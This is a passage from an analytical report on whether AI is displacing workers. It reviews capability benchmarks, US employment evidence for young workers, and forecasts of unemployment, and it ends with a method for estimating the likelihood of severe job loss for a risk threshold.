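Published results rarely include enough data to fill in such a table. The Center for AI Safety capped Fable 5's spending at $150 a project. Each success would have cost about $950, well above the average professional's price, if the model had always reached the cap, but most projects finished below it, so the real figure was lower. Mazeika and colleagues also propose a measure called "autoflation", which is how much the cost of completing all the projects falls when the cheapest successful worker, human or AI, does each one. It omits the cost of failed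 attempts and checking, so for the $175 row it would show a saving of 37 per cent, when the firm actually saves 12.5 per cent.

The share of the field that the projects represent also matters. If similar projects make up half of the paid work, passing 40 per cent of them amounts to 20 per cent of the work. In a field of 50,000 people, that is the labour of 10,000, before any change in demand. But test designers may choose tasks for reasons other than how well they represent the work. For *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) picked fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design and quantitative trading, and deliberately left out government and real estate. A pass rate of 40 per cent on their test would therefore be little guide to how much of a town hall clerk's work AI can do. They add that many tasks are already not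 worth the price of using Fable 5.2.

### Which indicators could support a threshold now

Tests on whole projects, with human judges, are the best basis for a capability threshold at present. They compare finished work with what a professional delivered, and Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of the 240 projects in their Remote Labor Index private so that developers can't train models on them. A usable threshold could require that a model pass half of a secret sample of real payroll projects, judged by payroll professionals, at a cost per success below what those professionals charge. Somebody would first have to build that sample, because the Remote Labor Index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work and was not meant to represent office employment.

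Even a good test is imprecise. With 240 projects, chance alone could move a score of 41 per cent by about six points in either direction, so a model with that score would not clearly exceed a threshold of 40 per cent. The best score also rose from 2.5 to 15.8 per cent in less than a year, so a regulator who tested once a year could have missed the whole rise.

GDPval leaves less room for improvement because the top score is near 80 per cent. Epoch's 11 tasks are too few for a legal limit, though other employers could copy the method. Adoption surveys can't support a capability threshold because they don't measure capability. But the employment-weighted rate and firms' stated plans would work well as a second condition, since they come from an official survey and show whether firms are acting on the test results.

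Much of the other evidence, including OpenAI's GDPval and Anthropic's Economic Index, comes from companies that sell the models. The Economic Index covers only Anthropic's own customers, so it could show falling automation just because some of them had moved to a rival. A high score currently helps a developer sell its model. If a high score could delay a release, the developer would have a reason to test with a small budget or a poor set-up, so an outside body would have to run any test on which a threshold depends.

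## What has happened to jobs so far

Frontier models' test scores have risen quickly, but American employment data show no sign that AI has put large numbers of people out of work. US unemployment was 4.2 per cent in September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers* (2026). Firms do seem to be hiring fewer people in their early twenties for jobs that AI could partly do, but economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI.

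### A widening gap among young workers

The best-known evidence comes from the records of ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed employment at the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compared employment in each group with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

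By June 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and risen by about 10 per cent in the other three. For every 100 young workers at the start, that left 89 in the exposed occupations and 110 in the others, a shortfall that Brynjolfsson and colleagues put at 19 per cent. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment grew by about 6 per cent in the whole sample and about 4 per cent in the most exposed group.

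The shortfall can exaggerate how many jobs have been lost. Suppose 100 young people work in exposed occupations and 100 in other ones, and ten who would have become bookkeepers become nursing assistants instead. That leaves 90 and 110, a shortfall of 18 per cent, although nobody is out of work. At the ADP firms, growth in less exposed jobs made up for most, but not all, of the decline in more exposed ones. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 1.9 per cent, while it grew in every older age group.

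Firms mostly cut these jobs by hiring fewer people. The share of young workers leaving their jobs also fell after 2022, and it fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in those with little exposure. A wave of layoffs would have raised that share. Base pay has hardly diverged, but the records leave out bonuses, overtime and stock, so cuts to those would go unnoticed.

The declines are also largest where people tend to hand whole tasks to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations using Anthropic's data on how people use Claude. An occupation one standard deviation higher on the automation measure had employment growth about 10 percentage points lower among 22- to 25-year-olds, and the difference shrank steadily with age. Occupations where Claude more often assisted workers had slightly faster employment growth among those over 40. The automation result is probably the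 study's best evidence that AI is involved, because it's hard to see why higher interest rates would hurt young people most in the jobs that Claude's users automate.

### What changed between the 2025 and 2026 versions

In the November 2025 version of the study, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) reported a headline relative decline of 16 per cent. They compared more and less exposed young workers within the same firm, so a company-wide hiring freeze would affect both groups and cancel out. The 19 per cent in the August 2026 revision has no such adjustment, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

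Measured the same way, the simple gap has grown, but the comparison within firms has become less clear. The within-firm figures below use the same rules for including firms.

| Workers aged 22 to 25 | Data to July 2025 | Data to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shortfall in the two most exposed groups, no adjustment | 15% | 19% |
| Relative decline in the most exposed group, within firms | 11% | 5%, not statistically significant |
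| Relative decline in the second most exposed group, within firms | 10% | 12% |

Much of the change in the middle row may come from data processing. About 30 per cent of the records lack a job title, and in the revision Brynjolfsson and colleagues filled in many of these gaps from workers' own histories. They also improved how they match ADP's job codes to exposure scores. When they include more of the smaller firms, the decline in the most exposed group is about 7 per cent and statistically significant. The simple gap is therefore well established for these firms, but it is less certain that the most exposed jobs have declined relative to other jobs at the same employer.

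### Interest rates, over-hiring and other explanations

A comparison between occupations misstates AI's effect if something else hit the exposed ones at the same time. The Federal Reserve, for example, began raising interest rates in March 2022 and had raised them by more than 5 percentage points by the summer of 2023, according to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026). Higher rates make borrowing more expensive, and firms that expect weaker business often stop hiring before they lay anyone off.

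Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, economists at Google, think interest rates explain the pattern better than AI does. In *Looking for the Ladder* (Economic Innovation Group), they point out that almost half of the decline among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. For AI to be the cause, firms would have had to decide within about six months of ChatGPT's release that it could replace these workers. Google sells AI, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection about timing is strong.

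In their reply, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues used estimates of how strongly employment in each occupation responds to interest rates. The occupations most exposed to AI are generally less sensitive to rates, while construction, for example, is highly sensitive but has little exposure to AI. In the August revision, adjusting for this sensitivity changes the relative decline in the most exposed group only from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. The gap also kept widening long after rates peaked. However, the sensitivity estimates predate 2020, mostly reflect goods-producing industries, and do not distinguish young workers from older ones.

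They largely conceded the point about timing. When they compare workers within firms, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and they now think other causes explain at least part of the earlier fall. AI is a more plausible cause of a decline that starts in 2024, because by then firms had had time to buy it and reorganise. The 19 per cent figure counts from November 2022, so it overstates AI's effect.

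The end of pandemic over-hiring is a related explanation. Exposed occupations did unusually well in 2020, when office workers could work from home and many restaurants and shops closed. Employment of young workers in the most exposed group rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed group between 2018–19 and mid-2020, then fell by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the boom, and the other 17 took relative employment below its pre-pandemic level. Measuring from mid-2020 instead of 2019 would therefore nearly double the decline attributed to AI. November 2022 is a fairly good starting point because the two groups were by then roughly back to their pre-pandemic relative positions.

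A tax change also made programmers more expensive. From 2022, American companies could no longer deduct the full cost of research and development, including software development, in the year they spent the money. But excluding technology firms and computer occupations makes little difference to the gap, which suggests that the tax change isn't the main cause.

Offshoring is harder to rule out, because American payroll records would look the same whether a firm replaced a junior analyst in Ohio with software or with somebody in Manila. Brynjolfsson and colleagues partly get around this by looking at jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. Even among these jobs, young people's employment has grown more slowly in the ones exposed to AI, so offshoring and remote work are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Lambert and Schindler, who used online career profiles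 and job adverts, found that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring weakens considerably once they account for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed the same method as closely as ADP's records allowed and still found a link. The disagreement may come from the data or from how each team defines a junior worker.

The most serious problem for the AI explanation is that exposed jobs are mostly graduate jobs, so anything that hurts young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, can look like an effect of AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation, the relative decline in the most exposed group falls from 18 to 9 percentage points. In their shorter sample, which starts in 2021, it falls from 19 to 6 points and is no longer statistically significant.

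But the adjustment may also remove part of AI's real effect. If AI is best at what people learn from textbooks and lectures, it would replace graduates first, and the larger figure is closer to the truth. Exposed occupations in which fewer than 30 per cent of workers have a degree also declined, which supports the AI explanation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two figures as the ends of a range and say they have not estimated a causal effect.

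### National surveys

The ADP sample includes few firms with under ten workers and overrepresents people in exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked their result against the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households, for 2022 to 2024. Employment of young workers in the most exposed group fell by 13.2 percentage points relative to the least exposed group in the ADP sample, but by only 2.2 points in the national survey, a decline small enough to be due to chance.

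The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, where the gap is 23 points in ADP and 21 in the survey. They differ most in education, health and public administration, where exposed young workers did 24.5 points better than the less exposed in the survey but 7.4 points worse in ADP. Some young people who would once have joined an insurer may have found office jobs at hospitals and councils that aren't in the ADP sample. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey also explain some of the difference. Either way, it would be a mistake to apply the 19 per cent figure to the whole country.

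Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for an effect on the people who seem most at risk. They used the Current Population Survey, the monthly source of the official unemployment rate, to study people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. Unemployment among young graduates is nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year because so many start looking for work at once. Fairlie and Wu therefore compared the summer of 2026 with the four previous summers. They also compared recent graduates with older graduates and with young people without degrees.

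They found no spike in graduate unemployment in 2026 and no significant rise relative to either comparison group. The result was the same when they also counted as unemployed those graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking, which raises the rate by nearly two points. Unemployment in 2026 was somewhat related to whether an occupation allows remote work, which fits Lambert and Schindler's explanation better than the AI one.

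Comparing young graduates with young people without degrees helps rule out a recession, which would affect both groups, and comparing them with older graduates helps rule out a general fall in demand for graduates. But these comparisons can fail, for example if AI also hurts young people without degrees who work in call centres. Three of the four earlier summers also came after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so they are not free of AI either. If the effect of AI had grown slowly since 2023, it would have raised the figures for those years too, making a jump in 2026 harder to see.

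*Class of 2026*, from the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a US research organisation, makes a simpler version of the argument. Unemployment has risen over the past three years among both young graduates and young people without degrees, although the graduates are far more likely to work in exposed occupations. EPI concludes that AI is probably not behind the weak labour market. The rise in both groups is good evidence that something other than AI has hurt young workers in general, but weaker evidence against a smaller, additional effect on exposed jobs, because unemployment can rise in two groups for different reasons.

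The Yale Budget Lab, which regularly updates its analysis of AI and jobs, also found no clear effect. Its 14 October analysis found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). The mix of occupations had not clearly shifted with AI's arrival either. Tracking that mix would detect a rapid change across many occupations, but it would hardly detect a fall in the number of 23-year-olds in an occupation that keeps its older staff.

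### Slower job finding

Economists at two regional branches of the Federal Reserve found a link between exposure to AI and unemployment. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) shows that since late 2022 unemployment has risen more in occupations with greater exposure to AI, especially among young workers. People in these occupations are taking longer to find new jobs, but they are not losing or leaving their jobs faster than before.

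In *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates*, Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) used work histories to separate people who are almost always employed from people who want steady work but lose their jobs more often. Between November 2022 and September 2025, the rate at which unemployed people found jobs fell by 13 percentage points for the first group and 2 points for the second. In the Great Recession, the falls were 19 and 10 points, so the recent decline is unusually concentrated among people with stable careers. It is largest for those whose last job was in an occupation exposed to AI, such as programming or financial analysis.

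A companion article, *Aggregate or Structural?* (2026), estimates how much each group contributed to the overall slowdown since July 2023. People with stable careers in exposed occupations account for at most about a third of it, because few of them are unemployed at any one time. People in less exposed occupations account for about half. So even if AI explained all of the slowdown among people with stable careers in exposed occupations, most of the overall slowdown would have other causes.

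Borovičková and Macaluso call AI the driving force behind the part that is specific to exposed workers, but their evidence does not support so strong a claim. They measure exposure by comparing job tasks with AI patents, and employers also hired heavily in the high-scoring occupations during the pandemic. They note that a similar gap opened briefly in the early 2000s and attribute it to the spread of personal computers. But the dot-com crash put many programmers out of work in the same years, so it is easy with this method to confuse the effects of a new technology with those of a slump in the industry that makes it.

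### Firms that buy AI and firms that blame it

Researchers can also look for an effect by comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't. Ramp, a financial software company, and Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, studied AI spending and staff numbers at more than 21,000 American firms from early 2021 to early 2026. At the firms that spent most on AI, entry-level staff numbers rose by 12 per cent in the two years after adoption, according to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). The economist Anders Humlum told NPR, the American public radio network, that these heavy users "are hiring more than anyone else".

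The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that buying AI usually leads a firm to cut junior jobs. But it doesn't show that AI creates them, because growing sales give a firm both the money to buy AI and a reason to hire. A growing firm may also be taking customers from a shrinking rival, and this comparison would not count the rival's lost jobs as an effect of AI.

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, a 2025 working paper by Humlum and Vestergaard, links surveys of Danish workers to official registers of employment and pay. It is one reason Bengio and colleagues described the evidence as showing no effect on overall employment. The registers cover nearly everyone, which avoids the problem with ADP's sample. But the Danish results describe the first years of chatbots, before AI agents could carry out long tasks by themselves, and they may not hold for countries where firms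 can dismiss staff more easily or have adopted AI faster.

Companies' own explanations for layoffs are a poor substitute for such comparisons. TechEquity argues that many layoffs blamed on AI had nothing to do with it, and that firms were correcting pandemic over-hiring or trying to impress investors. It points to earnings calls and financial filings in which companies gave investors other reasons, often in the same quarter that executives cited AI to journalists. TechEquity is an advocacy group with a reason to look for such cases, and it does not estimate how common they are. A company that fears bad publicity can also do the opposite, replacing people with software and blaming the economy.

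Counting layoff announcements can overstate AI's effect on jobs or miss it. Suppose a firm hired 300 support staff in 2021, needed only 200 by 2024, and announced 100 redundancies on the day it introduced a chatbot. If the chatbot does the work of 20 people, AI explains a fifth of the layoffs, but the firm may attribute all of them to AI. A second firm that needed all 300 might introduce the same chatbot and let 20 people leave without replacing them. It would make no announcement, so the count would miss those 20 jobs.

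### The missing white-collar jobs

*Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, gives the largest number in the recent debate. It estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if employment had followed its 2005–19 trend. Actual white-collar employment is about 31.9 million, compared with about 33.4 million on that trend (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has also fallen outright, by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

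The 1.5 million shortfall depends heavily on the assumed trend. If white-collar employment would have grown 0.2 percentage points a year more slowly than it did before the pandemic, for instance because more people were retiring, the shortfall after seven years would be about 470,000 smaller. The estimate also assumes that nothing else changed after 2019. Burning Glass and RAISE US mention higher interest rates and the end of pandemic hiring as possible causes, so their figure is best read as the combined effect of all the causes.

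They also compared job adverts. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of adverts in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 per cent below its average for 2021 to 2026, while in the broader economy it had hardly changed. This is a modest fall. An average share of 20 per cent, for example, would have dropped to between 18.4 and 19.4 per cent. The fall could come from more adverts for senior staff as well as from fewer for juniors, and the average includes the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022, which may make the recent figures look worse. Even so, the contrast with other industries fits the ADP evidence that firms have become less willing to take on beginners.

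### Which findings conflict

Most of these studies measure different things, so many of their apparent contradictions disappear on a closer look.

| Evidence | What it measures | Who or what it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Jobs held by young people in exposed occupations at ADP firms | Young people who found similar work at other employers |
| Fairlie and Wu | Unemployment among recent graduates in all occupations | Graduates who took jobs that don't need a degree |
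| Borovičková and Macaluso | How quickly people leave unemployment | People who gave up looking, since they also leave unemployment |
| Ramp and Revelio Labs | Entry-level jobs at firms that buy AI | Jobs lost at those firms' competitors |
| Burning Glass and RAISE US | White-collar jobs compared with an earlier trend | The cause of the shortfall |

The ADP results and those of Fairlie and Wu can both be right. If a graduate can't get a job as an analyst and works in a café instead, employment in an exposed occupation is lower but unemployment is no higher. Her lower pay is a harm, but neither study measures it.

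Total unemployment can stay almost flat for the same reason. In the imaginary country of 30 million workers, suppose employers in exposed occupations hire 100,000 fewer young people than usual. If 60,000 of them find other jobs, 20,000 stay at university and 20,000 look for work, the unemployment rate rises by less than 0.07 percentage points. A small change in interest rates or oil prices could easily hide an increase that small.

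Borovičková and Macaluso find the largest decline in the rate of finding a job among people with stable careers, while employment among experienced workers in the ADP data has hardly been affected. Both can be true, because the rate at which unemployed people find jobs can fall a lot with little effect on total employment. Suppose six of every 1,000 experienced workers lose their jobs each month. If 30 per cent of those out of work find a job in any given month, about 20 are unemployed at a time. If only 20 per cent do, about 30 are. The rate of finding a job has dropped by a third, but employment has fallen only from 980 to 970, or by about 1 per cent.

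The studies disagree more about beginners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that beginners are the main group affected, whereas Borovičková and Macaluso find only a modest fall in the rate at which new entrants find jobs. This may be partly because "new entrants" include school leavers applying to supermarkets. New entrants also have no previous occupation, so it is hard to tell which of them wanted a job exposed to AI. A graduate who lost her first job after a year would count as a young worker in the first study but as a job loser, not a new entrant, in the second. These differences could explain the whole disagreement, but nobody has shown that they do.

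Kaymak and the Yale Budget Lab disagree more directly. Kaymak finds that unemployment has risen with AI exposure, while the Yale Budget Lab finds no connection with AI use. If employment fell with exposure but not with use, that would suggest AI isn't the cause. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues find the sharpest declines for exposed young workers in the states that use Claude most, which suggests that AI is contributing. The dispute over remote work is also unresolved, because the two sides use nearly the same method and get different results.

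The evidence best supports the view that hiring of young people into occupations exposed to AI has slowed, that interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom caused much of the early decline, and that AI has probably added to it since about 2024. How much AI has added is still unknown. A relative decline of between 5 and 12 per cent among exposed young workers in the ADP sample would fit the within-firm estimates, but the national figure is probably lower.

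### How much harm the data could miss

These effects fall well short of the harms that would make displacement intolerable. Experienced workers who lost steady jobs have suffered the longest and deepest losses on record, but the ADP data show no general fall in employment among experienced workers. Long-serving American workers displaced in recent years, for any reason, have also found work again more often than those displaced around the 2008 financial crisis. The decline among young workers is spread across the country rather than confined to a few towns. In the most exposed occupations, their employment fell by about 21 per cent in the West, 13 per cent in the Northeast, 9 per cent in the Midwest and 7 per cent in the South.

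The number of people involved is also limited. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10 per cent of the ADP sample, and 57 per cent of them were in the two most exposed groups in November 2022. A 19 per cent shortfall among young workers in those two groups is at most about 1 per cent of all jobs in the sample. The gap in the national survey was only a sixth as large over the period both sources cover, which would be about 0.2 per cent of jobs. Many of those affected will have found other work.

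Duration is the most worrying dimension. The gap has widened for more than three years, and people who start their careers in a bad labour market can earn less for years. None of these studies follows the young people firms did not hire, so nobody knows what they are earning or whether they will catch up. There are no AI data on the best measure proposed earlier, the number of displaced workers who still earn much less two years later.

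Studies that find no effect can also be consistent with quite large ones. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (2026) examines this problem, but it has to define workers' responses differently for the American unemployment data and the Danish data, so its results do not combine easily into a single limit. For the youngest workers, the national survey is compatible with anything from a relative decline of 5.5 per cent to a gain of 1.1 per cent between 2022 and 2024. The survey therefore could not distinguish no effect from a shortfall of up to 55,000 jobs for every million young people in the most exposed occupations.

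The uncertainty is greater for older workers because there are so many of them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that employment of 35- to 40-year-olds grew at almost exactly the same rate in the most and least exposed groups, but with a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. If 30 million experienced Americans work in highly exposed jobs (a round figure for illustration), a decline of 3 per cent would be 900,000 jobs, well within a margin of that size. Even if all 900,000 were looking for work, the unemployment rate would rise by only about half a percentage point. If a third of them still earned much less two years later, 300,000 people would have suffered lasting harm, and none of the studies published so far would have identified them.

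## How likely severe job loss is

A risk threshold limits the likelihood of a harm, so anyone who sets one for jobs has to estimate how likely severe job loss is. No economy has yet adopted AI that can do most office work, so there are no past cases to base that estimate on. Forecasts rely instead on economic models, surveys and personal judgement, and they range from almost no change in unemployment to a rate of 20 per cent.

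### Goldman Sachs and the next recession

The investment bank Goldman Sachs bases its estimate on a model in which its economist Joseph Briggs assumes that AI will eventually raise productivity in the United States and other developed economies by 15 per cent. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, Briggs calculated in October that this would displace up to 9 per cent of workers, and that slower hiring would reduce employment by a further 3 per cent.

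The estimate has risen although the productivity assumption has not changed. In August 2025, Briggs and his colleague Sarah Dong put displacement at 6 to 7 per cent, within a wider range of 3 to 14 per cent. By June 2026, Briggs's figure was about 9 per cent, or 15 million Americans over ten years, which is still well within the 2025 range.

Briggs expects new jobs to absorb the workers AI displaces. Market Signal's *Goldman Sachs Exchanges* (2026), a summary of a podcast he appeared on, reports that he expects unemployment to rise by less than one percentage point a year. According to the Miami Herald, the American economy creates about 30 million jobs a year and destroys 29 million, so creating jobs 5 per cent faster would be enough to re-employ everyone AI displaces.

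Briggs also found that firms mostly automate during recessions. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, held steady while the economy grew but dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020. He studied 25 occupations that earlier technologies had disrupted and found that employment in them fell by an extra 4 per cent over five years for every percentage point that national unemployment rose. Recessions hit factories hard whatever the technology, so automation may not explain the whole pattern. But if weak demand were the only cause, routine jobs should have regained their earlier share of employment afterwards, and they never did.

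### Why speed matters

The number of people out of work because of AI at any moment depends on how many lose their jobs each year and how long each of them takes to find another:

extra unemployment = (share displaced ÷ years the transition takes) × years each person is out of work.

If AI displaces 9 per cent of workers over ten years, 0.9 per cent lose their jobs each year. If each is out of work for six months, about half of them are unemployed at any one time, which adds 0.45 percentage points to the unemployment rate.

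| Time in which 9% of workers are displaced | Each out of work for six months | Each out of work for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years | +0.45 points | +0.9 points |
| Five years | +0.9 points | +1.8 points |
| Two years | +2.25 points | +4.5 points |

Six months is a reasonable assumption for how long it takes to find a new job in a healthy economy. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 22 per cent of unemployed Americans found a job each month between 2010 and 2019, which implies an average wait of about four and a half months. Goldman research (described in Fortune, 2026) found that people who lose jobs in occupations disrupted by technology take about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers.

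In a two-year transition, more people would compete for the same openings and would probably wait longer for work. Unemployment may therefore rise by 4.5 percentage points, compared with 0.45 points in a ten-year transition. A transition five times as fast could thus raise unemployment ten times as much.

If the 15 million workers in Goldman's estimate were displaced over ten years, the number of jobs lost each year would rise by about 5 per cent from the current 29 million. If they were displaced over two years, it would rise by about 26 per cent. To re-employ them as fast as they lost their jobs, the economy would have to create jobs 5 per cent faster in the first case and 25 per cent faster in the second.

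Goldman's recession finding makes its ten-year average less reassuring. Suppose two thirds of the 9 per cent lose their jobs in a single two-year recession and take nine months to find work. AI would then add 2.25 percentage points to the unemployment rate, on top of the rise the recession would have caused anyway. The formula also leaves out people who stop looking for work and the jobs lost when unemployed people spend less.

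### Amodei's warning

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20 per cent within five years. This is a personal judgement, and his more recent statements are less specific. In a June 2026 essay, mainly about what governments should do, he called large and lasting job loss quite likely even if governments and companies try to soften it, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng), in *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪：AI可能会造成大规模、长期性的岗位流失* (2026). In November, Puri (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* that he had warned AI could replace "some" entry-level white-collar jobs within five years.

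The formula gives the number of workers AI would have to displace for the original forecast to come true. US unemployment was 4.2 per cent in September 2026, so reaching even 10 per cent would take a rise of 5.8 points. If displaced workers needed six months to find a job, AI would have to displace about 19 million Americans a year, compared with 1.5 million in Goldman's estimate. If they stayed out of work for three years, about 3.2 million a year would eventually be enough. Amodei's forecast is therefore much more plausible if AI leaves people without work for years, which is what he now emphasises.

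Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote in July that he saw no significant impact of AI on the US labour market. He was describing the present, so this does not contradict CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about the future. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) presents it as a contradiction.

### What economists and forecasters expect

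The most detailed survey is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers questioned 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The respondents estimated the probability of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then forecast the economy in each case. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

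On average, the economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 per cent probability. Their median forecast for unemployment in 2030 was 5 per cent overall and 6 per cent if progress is rapid. They most often cited slow and uneven adoption as the reason they expected AI to add only modestly to growth. They pointed out that electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity.

These unemployment forecasts leave out most of the job loss that the same economists expect. They think 61.5 per cent of adults will be in the labour force in 2030 if AI progress is slow, but only 59.3 per cent if it is rapid. Among roughly 270 million Americans aged 16 and over, that is a difference of about 6 million people. Rapid progress would add only about 1.3 million to the number of officially unemployed people.

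Medians are also the wrong figures for a risk threshold, which concerns bad outcomes that may be improbable. Karger and colleagues combined the economists' full ranges of forecasts, which gave a 10 per cent chance that less than 56.9 per cent of adults will be in the labour force in 2030. The rate was 62.6 per cent in January 2025, and a fall to 56.9 per cent would mean about 15 million fewer people in the labour force. An ageing population explains part of the expected decline, and the combined ranges are very wide in both directions, so this is not a 10 per cent chance of an AI disaster. But it shows that a median forecast of 5 per cent unemployment is compatible with serious concern about much worse outcomes.

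The survey also has weaknesses. Only two of the 69 economists came from the group Karger and colleagues recruited for being well known, and the answers predate every model released since February 2026.

### Three scenarios and a sceptic

In a September 2026 paper for the Anthropic Institute, Korinek, McCrory and colleagues model an economy in which AI takes over office and professional work and the people it displaces have to look for other jobs. They present three scenarios for 2030 and deliberately attach no probabilities to them.

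| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of that use that replaces workers | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for people per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Only the extreme scenario reaches the range in Amodei's forecast. Unemployment in that scenario reaches 15.2 per cent if office workers' wages fall very slowly, but only 3.1 per cent if wages adjust at once, in which case those workers earn 42 per cent less than they would have without AI. The model leaves out recessions and the effect of lower spending by people who lose their jobs, both of which could raise unemployment.

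Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 American adults in August 2026 what they expected from AI and put their answers into the model. The median result was 4.6 per cent unemployment, the same as in the substantial scenario.

The economist Daron Acemoglu estimates from a model that AI will add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity, which is output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain. Karger and colleagues cite this result as the most sceptical view. Korinek and colleagues still used his work as a benchmark in September, and their modest scenario is only slightly more optimistic about output.

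Acemoglu's figure is for productivity rather than jobs. He argues that most of the tasks AI could affect are of low value or hard to automate reliably, which suggests that AI will displace few people. But AI could still displace many while raising productivity only slightly, because firms can replace workers with software that is barely cheaper. Jan Hatzius, Goldman's chief economist, offers a forecast for unemployment that is, like Amodei's, a personal judgement. His "best guess", on a Goldman Sachs page for investors, is that the rate in ten years won't be very different from the current 4.1 per cent.

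None of these forecasts covers how many displaced workers would still earn much less two years later, which is the harm that matters most for defining intolerable effects. An assessor would have to estimate this number separately for each scenario.

### Building a likelihood from scenarios

The assessor first has to define the harm precisely, for example as AI raising US unemployment by at least three percentage points by the end of 2030. The assessor then lists scenarios that cover every possibility without overlapping. Each scenario needs a range for its probability and another for the probability of the harm if that scenario occurs. Multiplying the two for each scenario and adding the results gives the overall likelihood of the harm.

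The scenario probabilities below span the middle half of the economists' answers in the survey by Karger and colleagues, but the chances of harm are invented.

| AI progress by 2030 | Probability of the scenario | Chance of the harm in that scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 17–60% | 0–1% |
| Moderate | 32–65% | 1–5% |
| Rapid | 7–20% | 10–40% |

The scenario probabilities must add up to 100 per cent, so they can't all be at the top of their ranges. The most optimistic combination is 60 per cent slow, 33 per cent moderate and 7 per cent rapid. With the lowest chances of harm, the likelihood is 0 + 0.33 + 0.7, or about 1 per cent. The most pessimistic combination is 17 per cent slow, 63 per cent moderate and 20 per cent rapid. With the highest chances of harm, the likelihood is 0.17 + 3.15 + 8, or about 11 per cent.

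The assessor should report "between 1 and 11 per cent" and publish the table. An average of about 6 per cent would look precise but hide that reasonable assumptions can give estimates that differ by a factor of eleven. A regulator needs to know this when deciding what likelihood is acceptable. The table also shows that the rapid scenario contributes 8 of the 11 percentage points at the upper end, so the most valuable research would be on what happens to workers if AI progresses quickly.

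Even this range is probably too narrow, since half of the economists gave answers outside the middle half for any given scenario. Goldman's finding is also a reason to split each scenario into versions with and without a recession before 2030.

### What would change the estimates

Experts disagree about how fast AI will improve, how fast firms will adopt it and how much new work will appear. The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that differing views on how fast AI will improve explain most of the disagreement. But Karger and colleagues found that their respondents differed more about the economic effects of very capable AI than about when it would arrive. If they are right, higher test scores alone won't persuade many sceptical economists, and evidence about adoption and re-employment will matter more.

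For the next year or so, unemployment will be a poor guide to which scenario is unfolding. The slower hiring of young people seen so far would fit either the modest scenario or the start of the extreme one, and Korinek and colleagues find that their scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027. Differences in AI adoption should appear earlier. The researchers estimate that people and firms used AI for about 1.4 per cent of all work in mid-2026. On the growth paths they assume, this would rise by January 2028 to about 2.2 per cent in the modest scenario, 3.9 per cent in the substantial one and 7.5 per cent in the extreme one. Korinek told Axios in *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) that the next year or two will show how rapidly capabilities, adoption and productivity are growing, although other economic shocks could obscure the early signs.

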